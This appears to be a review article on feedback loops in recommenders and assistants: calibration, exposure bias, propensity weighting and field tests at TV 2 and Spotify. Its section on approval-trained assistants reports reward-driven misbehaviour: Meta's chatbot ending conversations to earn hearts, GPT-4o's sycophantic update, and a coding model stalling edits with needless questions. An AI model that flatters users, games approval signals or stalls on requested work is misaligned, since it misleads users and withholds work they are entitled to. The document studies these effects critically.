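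Designers can use the same property by giving a rare option more than its natural share of the reference data. Wei and colleagues wanted each of the four protected classes to keep at least 8% of the output, and assumed that images of those classes cost 25 to 30 times as much to collect as images of planes. Their method searches for the cheapest reference data that would meet this target even if users selected none of the protected images.

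| Reference data | Share of each round | Protected classes at round 20 | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes equal | 50% | 5.9% to 7.7% | 41,000 |
| All classes equal | 80% | 9.7% to 11.3% | 65,600 |
| Chosen by the method | 33% | 8.4% to 11.3% | 44,043 |

The method met the target for about two-thirds of the cost of the equal mix that also met it. To do so, it had to devote almost all of the reference data to the four protected classes. The reference data made up a third of the total, so each class had to fill about 24% of them to be guaranteed 8% of the total. Such reference data correct for expected losses instead of describing anyone's tastes, and they protect only the options that somebody listed.

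The method also relies on knowing how users choose outputs. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, show that if some selectors are careless or hostile, adding real data may not be enough to bring the model back in line with users' preferences.

### Several models in one loop

An assistant's outputs also end up in other companies' training data, and their models' outputs end up in its training data. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two models that each train on real data, their own outputs and the other model's outputs. If both use enough real data, the pair still settles at one stable point. But more selection by a model's users no longer reliably brings that model closer to what they want.

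In one test, both models generated images. The first model's users wanted warm colours, and the second's wanted cool ones. Each model's training data was half real images and half generated images that users had selected. The researchers then added 2,000 selected images to the first model's 8,000 training examples, raising the selected share from 50% to 60%.

When no more than 30% of the first model's generated data came from the second model, the extra selection made the first model's images warmer, as its users wanted. When the second model supplied a larger share, the same step made the first model's images suit its users less. The added data included more images from a model whose users wanted the opposite, and the two models kept influencing each other. Even after the addition, 40% of the first model's data and half of the second's were real, so having enough real data to keep the system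 stable doesn't ensure that users' choices have the intended effect.

The result matters for how companies choose reference data. Text collected from the web may not be independent of a company's assistant, even when others published it, because some of it may come from rival assistants trained on that assistant's outputs. Such text would carry the assistant's skew back into the loop. To keep a minority's share steady, the company would need examples that it knows came from people who hold the minority taste.

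## Whether engagement data records taste

Companies rarely ask people what mix of outputs they want. They infer it from engagement data, so a calibrated list follows a viewing history, and an assistant trained on reactions follows the tastes of the people who reacted. A choice enters the data only if someone saw the option, wanted it and then did something the company records. As a rough formula,

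recorded choices = people × chance of seeing the option × chance of wanting it × chance of leaving a record.

Of the four factors, only the chance that a user wants the option is a matter of taste, but a system that matches the log reproduces the effects of all four.

### What people had the chance to choose

*Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates exposure bias with a machine-learning researcher looking for papers to cite. The researcher sees 90% of the papers in machine learning and 60% of those in physics, and would cite 80% of the papers seen in either field. If each field has 100 papers, the researcher cites 72 in machine learning and 48 in physics. That looks like a 60:40 preference for machine learning, although the researcher likes both fields equally.

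Chen and colleagues list earlier recommendations, people's own searches, their friends and location, and the popularity of the item as things that affect what people see. A company can look up what it recommended, but it usually has no record of what a friend mentioned.

Position bias has a similar effect within a list. Eye-tracking studies that Chen and colleagues cite found that people look mainly at the first few results. This is why the action films at the bottom of the 70:30 viewer's list got less than their share of the choices. People also trust the ranking, so they may overestimate how well the top item suits them. Data on which items a person looked at could be used to correct for attention, but not for this overestimate.

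Ratings have gaps too. One survey compared ordinary ratings with people's ratings of randomly chosen items. People usually rate things they like, and they are more likely to rate an item if it is very good or very bad, so mild preferences are recorded less often than strong ones. People also change their ratings when they see other users' opinions first, which could hide a minority taste if those who hold it soften their scores to fit in.

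### Who supplies the feedback

Some people react to almost everything and others to almost nothing, so a group's weight in the data is its share of the feedback, not its share of the people. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users who leave 10,000 reactions, and the 200 users who like curt answers leave only 1,000 of those. This group is 20% of the users but gives 10% of the feedback, so a target based on reactions would make only 10% of answers curt. The gap matters even more if users' choices also decide which outputs the next model trains on, because a group with 10% of the choices can lose its preferred option completely where a group with 20% would keep it.

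Reweighting can fix this example. If each reaction from the smaller group counts twice and each from the larger group counts 0.89 times, the groups' weights become 20% and 80%. The company doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, because giving every user the same total weight has the same effect. This loses little precision, since the 10,000 weighted reactions are about as informative as 9,000 unweighted ones.

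However, no weight can help people who leave no reactions. If every message from Meta's chatbot had a 0.1% chance of getting a heart, a person who received 50 messages would have a 95% chance of leaving none. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so people who use the chatbot for other things probably have even less influence.

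Companies can also change each group's weight when they choose training examples. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. No character can supply more than 3% of the training conversations, and Meta also considers users' regions and languages when selecting conversations. The cap deliberately makes the data less proportional to use so that a few popular characters don't dominate.

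Other selection rules can skew the data by accident. Meta wanted to train on conversations where the model did badly, so it tried choosing those whose answers had the lowest average reward. This over-represented role-play and romantic conversations fourfold, because they tend to be long, and long conversations get lower scores whatever their quality.

### A target that moves

Calibrating to a person's history assumes that the history reflects their taste, but much of it may reflect earlier recommendations. Suppose the 70:30 viewer spends a year with lists that are 90% romance and watches films in that proportion. The recent history is then 90:10, and a list of ten calibrated to it has one action film instead of three. The list's miscalibration score is zero, so the company's own measure can't detect the distortion. If the viewer keeps following the lists, calibration preserves the distortion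 and the score stays at zero. The profile drift in the simulation by Mansoury and colleagues would corrupt a calibration target in the same way.

Tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender. *Beyond Static Calibration* (Lin, Mansoury and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who reads spy thrillers for seven years, then historical novels for a year, then science fiction for two. At a steady reading pace, the full history is 70% thrillers, 10% historical novels and 20% science fiction. A list with one historical novel for every two science-fiction books would fit the last three years exactly, but score about 2.9 on Steck's measure against the full history, far worse than the 1.13 for a list of ten romances.

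To find out how much history to use, Lin and colleagues trained a recommender on each user's most recent period, then on the two most recent periods, and so on. They used about two months of data from 1,411 users of the short-video app Kuaishou and eight years of data from 865 readers on the book site Goodreads. Recommendations were best calibrated with the last five days of video viewing and the last three and a half years of reading. Five days also gave the most accurate video recommendations, but book recommendations kept getting more accurate as the researchers added older data. The amount of history affected calibration less for books, where tastes change more slowly.

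The study is preliminary and covers only very active users. It also can't show whether the best window reflects people's tastes or the app's influence on them, since the current recommender has shaped recent viewing more than any other part of a history. A short window can also miss minor interests. The Kuaishou users watched about 20 videos a day with interest, so five days is about 100 videos. An interest that accounts for 3% of someone's viewing has a 5% chance of not appearing among them.

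Older history may come from before the current recommender, so it can preserve interests that the recommender later crowded out. But it also preserves interests that the person has dropped, such as the seven years of thrillers. A company could avoid both problems by asking people what mix they want, but many won't answer or keep their answers up to date, and some will describe what they wish they watched, such as more documentaries, rather than what they will watch.

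Lin and colleagues did not test stated preferences or retrain the recommender on users' responses to its recommendations, so their results can't settle the choice between engagement history and stated preferences. Items people found by searching may be the most reliable part of a history, because the recommender didn't suggest them. But searches miss anything the person has never heard of. A sensible target would probably combine recent history with answers to occasional questions about taste, and give extra weight to what people searched for.

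### Weighting by the chance of exposure

The standard correction for exposure bias is inverse propensity weighting. The propensity is the chance that the person saw the option, and each recorded choice counts as 1 divided by that chance. For the machine-learning researcher,

machine learning: 72 × 1/0.9 = 80

physics: 48 × 1/0.6 = 80.

The corrected counts are equal, as the researcher's preferences are.

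The propensity estimates don't have to be exact. Gupta and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that weighting reduces the bias if every estimate is below 1 and above π/(2 − π), where π is the true propensity. For physics, π is 0.6, so the lower limit is about 0.43. At that limit, the 48 citations count as 112, which is as far above the true count of 80 as 48 is below it. An estimate of 0.8 is too high, but it gives a corrected count of 60, which is still closer to 80 than 48 is.

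Estimating propensities at all is the harder problem. A researcher who cites 72 of a field's 100 papers may have seen 90 and liked 80% of them, or seen all 100 and liked 72%, and the citation count is the same either way. Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that exposure depends only on the fields of the two papers. This assumption may work well on average but not for someone with unusual reading habits, who is also more likely to have unusual tastes.

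The test of the method used 41,600 real papers with simulated exposure and citations. In the simulation, authors saw 70% to 100% of the papers in their own field and 10% to 30% of those in other fields. Without correction, 67% of the citations the model predicted were ones authors would have made if they had seen every paper; with correction, 82% or 83% were. The estimated propensities were off by about 19% on average. On real citation data, where nobody knows which papers an author saw, the corrected models predicted actual citations about as well as the uncorrected one. Their correct recommendations came from a slightly wider range of fields.

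Gupta and colleagues also studied what happens when a system retrains on responses to its own recommendations. Suppose it recommends 60 papers from a researcher's own field and 40 from another. The researcher cites 80% of the papers from their own field and 40% of the others, which gives 48 and 16 citations. The next version recommends fields in proportion to these counts, so the split goes from 60:40 to 75:25 in one round.

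Each round multiplies the odds in favour of the author's own field by the ratio of the two citation rates. The table applies this rule to an author who sees 90% of the recommended papers in their own field and 60% of those in the other.

| Rounds | No correction, fields equally appealing | Corrected, fields equally appealing | Corrected, author would cite 80% of own field and 60% of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
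| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 57% |
| 5 | 88% | 50% | 81% |
| 10 | 98% | 50% | 95% |

The figures are the share of recommendations that come from the author's own field. Correction stops the growth if the two fields are equally appealing, but a real difference in appeal still compounds, because the correction adjusts for whether authors notice a recommended paper but not for how often the system recommended each field. Also dividing by each field's share of recommendations would hold the last column at 57%.

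Gupta and colleagues tested the correction in a simulation using 410 papers in two broad fields. They recommended 20 papers for each, simulated which ones its authors would cite, and retrained on the results several times. As the theory predicts, the share of recommendations from a paper's own field rose over time in both fields without correction and stayed stable with it. They made simulated exposure depend on field, as the method assumes, so the test shows that the correction works when that assumption holds.

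Weighting also makes estimates noisier, as Chen and colleagues warn. Suppose 30% of 1,000 people would choose an option, but only 1% of the 1,000, or ten people, see it. About three of those ten choose it, and each choice counts 100 times, so the corrected total is about 300, which is right. But one choice more or fewer changes the total by 100, so chance alone can easily make a 30% taste look like 20% or 40%.

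The developers of a citation recommender have to guess what authors have read. An assistant's developers have an advantage, because they can calculate the probability that their model would produce a particular answer. That probability applies only to the exact wording, though, so they would have to sample many answers to estimate how often the model gives a certain kind of answer.

### Exploration and its cost

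A system can also improve its data by exploring, or sometimes showing options it doesn't expect to do well. If it picks these options at random, the responses to them are free of the recommender's influence. Chen and colleagues describe this as simple and effective, but warn that it makes the service worse for users and reduces the company's profit.

Suppose a streaming service fills one slot in each list of ten with a random film from a catalogue of 10,000. If people play 10% of ordinary recommendations and 1% of random ones, total plays fall by 9%. Across a million lists, each film would appear about 100 times and be played about once, which is too little to learn who likes it. Spread evenly over 19 genres, the same million random slots would give each genre more than 50,000. Random exploration can therefore measure interest in broad categories with a reasonable loss of plays, but it is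 a slow way to learn about rare tastes.

More selective methods use reinforcement learning to explore where the information should be most useful in the long run. Chen and colleagues note that these methods are hard to train and to evaluate from old logs. Exploring even a little also limits the weights in the previous method, because if every option has at least a 1% chance of appearing, no choice gets a weight above 100.

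Exploration does more harm when an assistant gives only one answer. If 5% of users like an unusual style and the assistant tries it on people at random, 19 out of 20 trials go to someone who doesn't want it. Offering the unusual style as a second draft reduces the harm, because everyone still gets the usual answer.

### Options that never appear

Both corrections fail if nobody ever sees the option. Weighting then has no choices to work with, and the weight would be 1/0, which is undefined. The guarantee that Gupta and colleagues prove for their method assumes a minimum exposure above zero, and part of the guarantee's margin of error grows tenfold if that minimum falls from 10% to 1%.

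Exploration can test only what the system can offer. A streaming service can't test demand for a film it hasn't licensed. An assistant can't sample a style that retraining has removed, or one that a cut-off such as nucleus sampling always excludes. An option that never appears gets no engagement, so in the log it looks the same as one nobody wants.

The same is true of people who have left the service and people who never react, because multiplying zero reactions by any weight still gives zero. A company can learn about these tastes only from outside the log, by asking people or collecting examples from those who hold them.

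### Assistants trained on approval

A further problem with reactions to an assistant is that people approve of some behaviour that doesn't serve them well. In the live test at Meta, hearts rose 28%, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. The training that produced those 28 extra hearts changed the tone of the whole model. It became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

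The model also said goodbye more often. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of messages with "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes ended conversations for no reason. Its helpfulness score, from a separate reward model, fell by 16%. A milder version, with a third of the weight on hearts, got 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%.

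Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with continued use. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts keeps people active. The largest gains in hearts came from role-play, relationship support and companionship. People who never leave hearts could have disliked the new tone without affecting the headline figure.

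OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update describes a similar case of approval displacing another aim. OpenAI believes that the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, combined with the other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users in small live tests seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery, and it launched the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In it, OpenAI promises to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to offer users more personalisation.

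OpenAI judged those live tests by aggregate figures, which can rise while a minority is worse off. Suppose 80% of users give 5% more thumbs-up after an update and the other 20% give 10% fewer. If all users gave thumbs-up equally often before the update, the total rises by 2%. If the smaller group gave only 10% of the thumbs-up, the total rises by 3.5%, so the update looks better when the smaller group gives less feedback.

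### What companies disclosed in 2026

By 2026 some companies had become more cautious about using reactions as a direct reward. Nie and colleagues cover 15 versions of Meta's character model and conclude that predicted thumbs-up and predicted chat continuation are unsuitable as direct rewards. Users often give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so a model trained on thumbs-up favours long answers over questions. Thumbs-up also cluster at the end of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can score well by recognising the task instead of judging the answer.

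Meta therefore used these predictions only to help rank candidate answers for the training data, and relied mainly on trained annotators' preferences. Over-optimising remained a risk. A reward model built from user conversations scored version 12 above the previous version 70.7% of the time, but engagement per active user fell by 2.9% in the live test. The team now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning sign.

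Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash, predicts a wider set of behaviours. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 signals, such as whether the user will agree, gain an insight or return within a week. They then simulated conversations in which the chatbot picked the best of four replies according to different combinations of these signals.

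Rewarding agreement alone produced 95% of the gain in predicted retention that came from rewarding a balanced mix of 26 signals. But simulated users wrote 2.4 fewer words per message and expressed less distress. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as people disclosing less rather than feeling better. Rewarding longer messages had the opposite effect and encouraged users to dwell on their problems. Rewarding predicted return directly achieved only half the gain of the mix, because it is hard to predict from a single reply whether someone will come back next week.

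The company trained a model on the mix and tested it for three weeks with about 6,700 users in each group. The share of users who returned after seven days rose by 2.6 percentage points, and users expressed more insight and appreciation. The company never deployed the agreement-only version, so the evidence for its effect on disclosure comes from simulated users. The researchers chose the weights in the mix by hand, so the result depends on their view of what is good for users as well as on what users did.

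According to a daily.dev summary of the post by Jackson and colleagues, Cursor's coding model learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary clarifying questions, apparently to avoid a negative reward. Meta's thumbs-up signal, by contrast, discouraged clarifying questions. The reports attribute both habits to the way the reward worked, though users of the two products may differ in how much they like such questions. A log of reactions therefore partly reflects which reactions the company decided to count.

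### Disagreement and smaller groups

None of these companies reported separate results for people with uncommon tastes. Han and colleagues divided their results by type of use, but an average for companionship chats can still hide differences between these people and other users.

One of Meta's experiments shows how a minority taste could go unnoticed. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each answer pair, then trained reward models on the judgments. On pairs where all three agreed, training raised the standard reward model's accuracy from 67% to about 71%. On the full set, scored against one randomly chosen annotator per pair, accuracy was 59% before training and at most 60% after. Nie and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the labels. Some of that noise could be real differences in taste, since two people who consistently want different things also produce conflicting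 labels. Nie and colleagues recommend measuring progress only on unanimous pairs, which would leave those differences out.

The closest thing to a minority measure in these disclosures is the rate of replies in the wrong language. Meta's character model often replied in English to people writing in Hindi, and the reward model shared this bias. To correct it, engineers collected extra comparisons and trained on examples of the failure from live conversations, rather than giving ordinary reactions more weight. On a deliberately difficult test set, the rate of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. An English reply to a Hindi message is much easier to detect than a reply in a tone the user doesn't like.

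## Whether calibration holds up in repeated use

In 2020 Mansoury and colleagues suggested that corrections for popularity would slow the feedback loop, because each round would add less skew to the data. No published study seems to have tested that idea with calibrated re-ranking yet. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach describe none in their survey, and *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that few researchers have studied how fairness corrections change a recommender in the long run. The closest evidence comes from simulations of simpler corrections and from live tests on two streaming services.

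### Corrections inside a simulated loop

Zhu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Popularity Bias*, tested a correction that lowers the scores of popular items. They used a model to fill in which of 3,406 films each of 1,000 people from MovieLens 1M would like. At each of 40,000 steps, one user visited and received 20 recommendations. Users were less likely to look at films further down the list, and they clicked on any film they looked at and liked. The recommender retrained after every 50 visits, about 800 times in all.

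Their measure of bias compares the share of its potential audience that each film has reached. If 500 people would like one film and 50 would like another, equal treatment might mean 200 clicks for the first and 20 for the second, which is 40% of each audience. A standard recommender quickly became almost as biased as one that just listed the most-clicked films, and stayed that way.

The correction divides each film's predicted score by its number of clicks raised to a power α. If α is 0.5, it divides the score of a film with 400 clicks by 20 and the score of a film with 100 clicks by 10, so the more popular film needs twice the predicted score to rank equally. With a fixed α, bias was lower than without the correction but kept rising. When the researchers raised α gradually from zero, bias rose at first and then fell steadily. They attribute the rise under a fixed α to the click data becoming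 denser and more uneven over time, which increases the model's own skew, so a fixed correction offsets less and less of it.

This only partly supports the 2020 hypothesis, since the fixed correction slowed the growth in bias but didn't stop it. Calibrated re-ranking might do better, because its penalty grows as a list moves away from the target, even if λ stays the same. But its target comes from the user's history, which the loop also changes. Finding out which effect is larger would take another simulation.

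Zhu, He and colleagues also changed the data the recommender learned from. When it trained only on clicks from randomly chosen recommendations, bias still rose, but much more slowly. Another method used the films that people had ignored. Suppose the model estimates a 50% chance that a user likes a film. The film is listed second, a position users look at 63% of the time, and the user doesn't click on it. The estimate then falls to 27%. This method reduced bias in the long run and increased clicks, because the recommender stopped showing popular films to people who didn't want them.

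Re-ranking can also change what the underlying model recommends. In *Break the Loop*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) simulated 20 rounds of music recommendations. At the start, women made up 25.4% of recommended artists, close to their 25.3% share of users' listening, so a comparison of overall shares would have found no problem. But the first woman appeared in about eighth place on average, while the first man appeared in first or second.

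The researchers moved every male artist down a fixed number of places, then retrained the model as if users had listened to all ten recommended artists. Moving men down seven places eventually raised women's share of recommendations almost 2 percentage points above their original share of listening, and moving them down 20 places raised it by more than 6. Ranking accuracy fell by an average of 4.9% and 15% respectively. In later rounds the re-ranker had to move fewer artists, because the retrained model was recommending more women by itself.

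That result could depend on the assumption that people listen to whatever they are shown. *It's Not You, It's Me* (Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer, 2024) therefore compared four kinds of simulated user over five rounds. One kind played everything, another played each artist half the time, and a third stopped partway down the list. The fourth also stopped partway but was 10% more likely to play male artists. The re-ranking method affected women's exposure much more than the kind of user did, and exposure changed little over the rounds.

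It is hard to conclude much about real listeners from this simulation, since none of the simulated users preferred particular artists. A listener who skips every unfamiliar artist would produce a very different log.

### Stable averages and drifting profiles

A system can keep a category's average share steady while individual users' shares change. In *Oh, Behave!*, Lesota, Geiger and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 rounds of retraining with 11,776 Last.fm users. In each round, every user added one of ten recommended tracks to their profile, with a slight preference for the top of the list. The researchers tracked the share of local music (by artists from the user's own country), which started at 18% on average. They also used Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far each profile's mix of local, American and other music moved from its starting point.

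| Recommender | Local share of recommendations after 100 rounds, relative to original profiles | Average drift of users' profiles |
|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | −3.5% | 0.08 |
| BPR | −6.6% | 0.08 |
| MultiVAE | −21.2% | 0.09 |
| NeuMF | −39.7% | 0.10 |
| ItemKNN | +0.4% | 0.12 |

ItemKNN, which recommends tracks similar to those a user has already played, kept the average share of local music almost unchanged, but its users' profiles drifted the most. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. If half the users start with 30% local music and half with 6%, and everyone ends up at 18%, the average is 18% both before and after.

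ItemKNN also kept profiles closest to their original mix of popular and obscure tracks. Keeping popularity in proportion therefore doesn't ensure that other parts of a person's taste stay in proportion, which is a reason to be cautious about calibrating on popularity alone.

Users in Finland, Poland, Russia, Japan and Italy drifted most under most recommenders. A small national catalogue is only part of the explanation, because Norway and the Netherlands also have small catalogues and their users drifted less. Earlier work by some of the same researchers suggests that Norwegian and Dutch listeners play more American music and less of their own, so they may have had less local music to lose.

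None of the recommenders in this simulation used calibrated re-ranking. The average profile began with about 194 tracks, so by the end the recommender had supplied about a third of its tracks. Real listeners who also find music elsewhere would probably drift less.

### The TV 2 field study

The Norwegian broadcaster TV 2 tested Calibrated Popularity on its streaming service, TV 2 Play. To prepare for the test, Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues compared several methods on stored viewing data in *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2022). Calibrated Popularity reduced the gap between people's histories and their lists from 0.286 to 0.123, but it lowered the average popularity of recommended films by only about 10%. Another method, which promotes less popular films, lowered it by 30% but widened the gap to 0.358. A calibrated list still gives hits to people who like hits, so it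 can suit individuals better without changing the overall totals much.

For the live test, Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues split the service's users into two groups of more than 10,000 each (*Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation*, 2023). One group received the usual film recommendations, and the other received the same recommendations re-ranked with λ at 0.9.

In a short pilot, the researchers found two problems they had not seen in stored data. Re-ranking a list of ten mostly changed the films at the end, which few people scrolled far enough to see, so the researchers re-ranked only the first five. They had also counted the top 20% of films as popular, as is common in the literature. By that definition, most users looked like fans of hits, and fewer than 30% of the test group saw any change, so they narrowed the popular group to the top 5%.

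The main test ran from December 2022 to March 2023 in three phases of about a month each. The second phase narrowed the popular group to the top 2.5%. The third replaced popular films with randomly chosen less popular ones, regardless of their predicted relevance. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for the usual recommendations first and the re-ranked ones second.

| Phase | Click-through rate | Different films shown | Different films watched |
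|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% count as popular | 24.87% / 25.18% | 3,038 / 2,682 | 2,545 / 2,884 |
| Top 2.5% count as popular | 18.91% / 18.12% | 2,860 / 2,242 | 2,540 / 2,954 |
| Random replacements | 22.59% / 23.10% | 2,625 / 2,542 | 2,492 / 2,960 |

Calibration had little effect on clicks in the first phase and reduced them by about 4% in the second, and both differences were only marginally significant. This is encouraging, because tests on stored data had led the researchers to expect a loss. But the clearest gain came in the third phase, when the system ignored relevance. Klimashevskaia and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply have been curious about films that hadn't been recommended to them before. A month is too short to tell whether that curiosity would wear off.

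The effect on popularity is less clear, since the study doesn't report the average popularity of the films people were shown or watched. The re-ranked group was shown fewer different films but watched 13% to 19% more different films. The researchers suggest that these users found something they liked sooner and scrolled less. However, in every phase this group watched more different films than its recommendations had shown, so some must have come from elsewhere on the service, and re-ranking may not explain the whole difference.

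The test also can't isolate the effect of retraining, because both groups' lists came from the same underlying recommender. If TV 2 retrained it on everyone's clicks, the re-ranked group's choices would have affected the other group's recommendations too.

### Predicting the mix on Spotify's homepage

Spotify has tested a form of calibration that doesn't match the proportions in a user's history. Suppose a quarter of a listener's sessions are commutes, and podcasts make up 65% of what they play on commutes and 5% of what they play at other times. Their history is 20% podcasts, so ordinary calibration would always fill two of ten places with podcasts, which is too few for commutes and too many for other sessions.

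Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits*, predict the best mix for the moment instead. A contextual bandit is an algorithm that chooses an option based on the circumstances, sees the result of that option only, and gradually learns which options work best when. Here the options are different mixes of music and podcasts, and the system builds each homepage in four steps:

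1. It collects information about the user and the moment, including past listening, device, time of day and day of the week.
2. A neural network estimates, for each possible mix, the chance that the user will play something from the page, and the system picks the mix with the highest chance.
3. Steck's greedy algorithm fills the page with rows of recommendations, using the chosen mix as its target.
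4. The system records a reward of 1 if the user plays something from the page and 0 otherwise.

The system explores in 1.5% of cases by drawing a mix at random. Drawing mixes close to the user's historical average worked better than drawing from all mixes equally, which often produced pages that people didn't want.

Spotify tested this system live against ordinary calibration, which matched recommendations to the previous 90 days of listening. The rate at which people played the podcasts they were shown rose by 36.6%, and the rate for all content rose by 3.9%. Total listening time rose by 1.3%, and the share of users who started playing something from the homepage rose by 1.5%. Spotify adopted the system in March 2025.

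The podcast figure divides plays by the number of times podcasts appeared, so showing podcasts 27% less often would produce the same increase even if plays hadn't changed. Feijer and colleagues say that podcast consumption rose, but they don't say by how much.

Both groups in the test had calibrated pages, so the results show that a target based on the moment earns more engagement than one based on history, but not how calibration compares with no calibration. The new system also isn't required to keep any proportion. If an all-music page were slightly more likely to get a play, the system would choose it, much as a policy trained on reward drops an answer that 49% of people prefer. Podcasts benefited here because predicting when people wanted them increased engagement, but a rarer interest might not benefit in the same way.

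The system's own outputs could also come to dominate its training data. The researchers trained the network on two weeks of logs. If Spotify keeps retraining on such a short window, almost all the data will soon come from pages the system arranged, apart from the 1.5% of choices made at random. Those random choices stay close to the user's history, which earlier pages have also shaped. Feijer and colleagues don't report how long the test ran or whether the system retrained during it, and they leave rewards for long-term satisfaction to future work.

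### How people respond to a changed list

For calibration to last, people's choices have to shift with the corrected list, making the next log more balanced too. Small user studies suggest they often do. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach describe one with 500 participants in which well-tuned calibration led people to choose less popular films without lowering their opinion of the recommendations. Participants noticed the change only when the system explained it. In another study, 40 Spotify users chose songs for their playlists from lists with different levels of popularity. The lists influenced their choices but had no significant effect on their satisfaction.

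Changes in recommendations may also affect what people choose for themselves. Ferraro and colleagues cite a Spotify field study by Epps-Darling and others in which a higher share of women in recommended music led to a continuing rise in their share of the music people found without the recommender. Lesota and colleagues cite an online study of news recommendations that found significant changes in readers' behaviour after the study had ended. If such effects are common, a correction could outlast the re-ranking that produced it. But the Spotify study did not track the other half of the feedback loop, which is how listeners' new habits changed later recommendations.

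### What a decisive test would need

A company could test whether calibration lasts by randomly assigning users to a calibrated or an uncalibrated recommender for the whole test, and training each recommender only on its own group's reactions. A shared log would mix the two effects. For example, if calibration raised a genre's share of plays from 10% to 14% in one of two equally active groups, the shared log would show 12%, and the next version of both recommenders would learn from that figure.

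Two more groups could use the same two systems without retraining. If the calibrated lists stayed balanced without retraining but not with it, retraining would be the likely cause of the imbalance. A recommender that is never retrained can't learn from data on new releases, so the comparison would have to cover only items available from the start.

The test would also need to span several rounds of retraining. Most of the simulated effects on women's exposure appeared within five rounds, but the fixed correction that Zhu, He and colleagues tested was still becoming less effective after hundreds. If a company retrained once a month, even six rounds would take half a year.

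Researchers should compare each list with the user's tastes at the start and with what the user says they want now, because an updated history may already contain the system's influence. They should also count people who leave and report results for uncommon tastes separately, which requires a large test. If 1% of users hold a taste, a group of 10,000 includes only 100 of them. If each of those 100 sees ten lists and clicks on a quarter of them, the click rates of two groups must differ by about 4 percentage points before the difference can be distinguished from chance. Detecting a difference of 1 point would take roughly 150,000 users in each group, or 600,000 across four groups. Many services have fewer users than that, though Spotify has more than 600 million.
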